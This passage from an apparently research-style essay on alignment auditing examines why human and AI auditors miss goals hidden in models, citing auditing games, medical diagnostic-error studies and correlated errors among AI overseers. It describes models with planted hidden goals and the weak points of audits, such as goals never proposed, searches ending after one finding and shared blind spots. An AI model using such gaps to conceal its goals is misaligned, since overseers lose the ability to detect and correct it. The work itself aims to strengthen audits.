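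Participants' final accuracy was 73% or 74%, depending on the group, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers kept the others from scoring higher, but the result raises that possibility.

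An earlier experiment by the same team gives some reason to show people more than one possibility. In it, 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. That half was more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In the experiment with freelancers, by contrast, GPT-4 wrote questions for one group to research to help them check its answer, and these didn't help. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

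Recchia and colleagues apply their concern to a person judging whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true. She may already expect it to be true, because the model is usually right about other things and her employer hopes for a good result. The extension is plausible, but they tested factual questions, not judgements about a model's goals.

### Failures to expect

The evidence supports some expectations about audits much better than others. The grades below are judgements, not estimates of frequency.

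| Failure | Evidence from audits | How strongly to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| The right goal never comes up | Observed repeatedly | Very strongly |
| A briefing or tool sets the agenda | Observed | Strongly |
| The auditor misreads contrary evidence | Observed, but the cause is uncertain | Strongly for unfamiliar goals |
| The auditor keeps the first idea | Reported, but not counted | Moderately |
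| The search ends after one finding | Not properly tested | Moderately |
| Confidence grows without feedback | Not measured | Strongly |

In the survey by Ely and colleagues, 82% of the physicians who described a missed diagnosis had not considered the right one at first. Investigator agents also have trouble thinking of the right hypothesis. On one group of models hostile to AI regulation, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when a tool that reads the model's internal activity showed it features related to regulation. The agent could evidently investigate the idea once something suggested it. A goal that no researcher has described should be at least as hard to think of. This is an inference, because every auditing game uses a goal that somebody has already thought of.

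Residents in Staal's experiment reached the right diagnosis in only 20% of cases when a colleague suggested a wrong one. The Petri summaries similarly diverted agents in audits. The effect of a wrong suggestion on search agents varied so much between models that a company should test its own auditor before deciding how much background to give it. The company could run the same audit with and without the background and compare the goals the auditor proposes each time.

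Auditors can also have the right evidence and explain it away. One of the students who misdiagnosed a child's heart defect suggested that someone must have misjudged the missing click. The agents that mistook growing enthusiasm for a wish to please users made a comparable error. An earlier commitment may not have caused their error, since an agent that had never heard of growing enthusiasm could misread the summary without having already formed a hypothesis. Auditors should expect this failure mainly when the real goal resembles a more familiar one.

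There is less evidence that auditors cling to a first idea of their own. The doctors who kept treating a brain tumour as vasculitis show how long this can last, and Bricken and colleagues report that their agent fixated on early hypotheses. But they did not publish a count, and self-proposed hypotheses had modest effects in Xiao and Yu's experiment. The experiment with dead ends suggests that the risk grows as failed work accumulates. For now, a moderate expectation of this failure seems right.

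AuditBench can't show whether agents stop after one finding, because the researchers kept prompting the agent to continue until it had used all its tokens. Real auditors have deadlines and can stop when they have something to report. Radiologists who find one abnormality are known to miss others, and Claude Opus 5 often answered without opening the second document. Some target models have faults from their original training in addition to the planted one. An auditor might correctly report one of these faults and never look for the more serious goal.

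Confidence without feedback is the most speculative item on the list, but there is reason to expect it because most auditors, like doctors who never hear what became of their patients, will not learn which of their conclusions were wrong. Suppose an auditor says she is 90% sure of each conclusion but is right only 70% of the time. A supervisor could test her on 20 solved cases and flag her as overconfident if she got 15 or fewer right. The supervisor would catch her about 76% of the time, and would wrongly flag an auditor who was right 90% of the time in only about 4% of tests. However, few auditors have judged 20 models whose goals they later learned. Bowman gave sensible probabilities in his audit of five models, but five cases are too few to establish that his confidence is generally accurate.

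### Whether several auditors share blind spots

Running one auditing agent many times does little to uncover goals that its underlying model almost never proposes. An auditor built on a different model might help find those goals, if it misses different ones.

The benefit of a second auditor depends on how much the two auditors' failures overlap. Suppose each misses 30% of hidden goals. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 9%. If the failures have a correlation of 0.8, both will miss about 26%, so the second auditor adds very little.

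*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of about this size. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures exaggerate how much the models' blind spots overlap, because the study calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters predicted coin tosses, and their forecasts varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. The correlation would arise because neither could foresee the toss, not because they shared a blind spot. Some of the study's questions may also have appeared in the models' training data with their answers.

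*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a better measure that removes the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. More capable models still made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If this trend continues, AI overseers will share more blind spots as people rely on them more.

Neither study tested auditors. In the search experiments, a wrong suggestion greatly harmed the searches of both GPT-5.6 models but had no detectable effect on those of three Claude models, which suggests that some differences between models remain useful. Auditors from different developers probably offer some protection, but less than the same number of independent auditors would. Researchers could test this directly by running several auditing models many times on each of AuditBench's 56 targets and checking whether the targets that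 one auditor nearly always misses are also missed by the others. They should compare auditors separately on each type of target, because some training methods make a behaviour harder for every auditor to find.

### What each explanation recommends

If premature closure is a bias, procedural rules should make auditors more reliable whatever the model's hidden goal is. The experiments with language models support this more clearly than most trials with clinicians do. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on transcripts the models had produced while thinking in opposites. Without any reminder to think this way, both models then did better at a new puzzle, in which they had to work out which objects switched on a machine. The smaller model also became better at correcting its own mathematical mistakes, solving 60% of the problems in one competition within five retries, up from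 33%. The larger model's gain on those problems could have been due to chance.

However, these number-triple puzzles need little specialist knowledge. Any model can propose a triple with no odd numbers. In an audit, the useful counterexample may depend on a possibility that the auditor has never considered. If she suspects sycophancy, a rule that she must look for evidence against it won't necessarily lead her to try a long conversation about unit conversions. Such rules should help most when the right goal is already among her guesses, for instance when she has to choose from a list of ten.

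If the problem is a lack of knowledge, nearly all auditors are novices, however intelligent they are. They need to study many solved cases, preferably of similar goals, to learn which observations distinguish one from another. The Brazilian residents who compared similar diseases improved only on those diseases, and auditors should likewise improve only on the kinds of goals they have studied. To test this, researchers could train some investigator agents on models with different kinds of warmth and others on models with different political loyalties, then give both groups new examples of each. If the agents improved only on the kind they had practised, that would favour the knowledge explanation. Equal improvement on both kinds would suggest that they had learned a general method.

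If early hypotheses are an efficient way to search, auditors should try to improve their first hypotheses instead of delaying them. Sprafka's students got no detectable benefit from withholding judgement, and an auditor with no hypothesis has little basis for choosing what to ask a model. She could begin with a broad survey of the model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that its agent that holds hundreds of conversations at once found the "spiritual bliss" state described in the Claude 4 system card, so a broad survey can find behaviour that nobody planted for a test.

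Evidence from the investigator agents tested so far most strongly supports improving the first set of ideas, since generated prompts helped these agents more than any other tool. But an auditor who must name a single goal also has to know which observations would rule out the others, and a broader survey would give her more possible goals to rule out.
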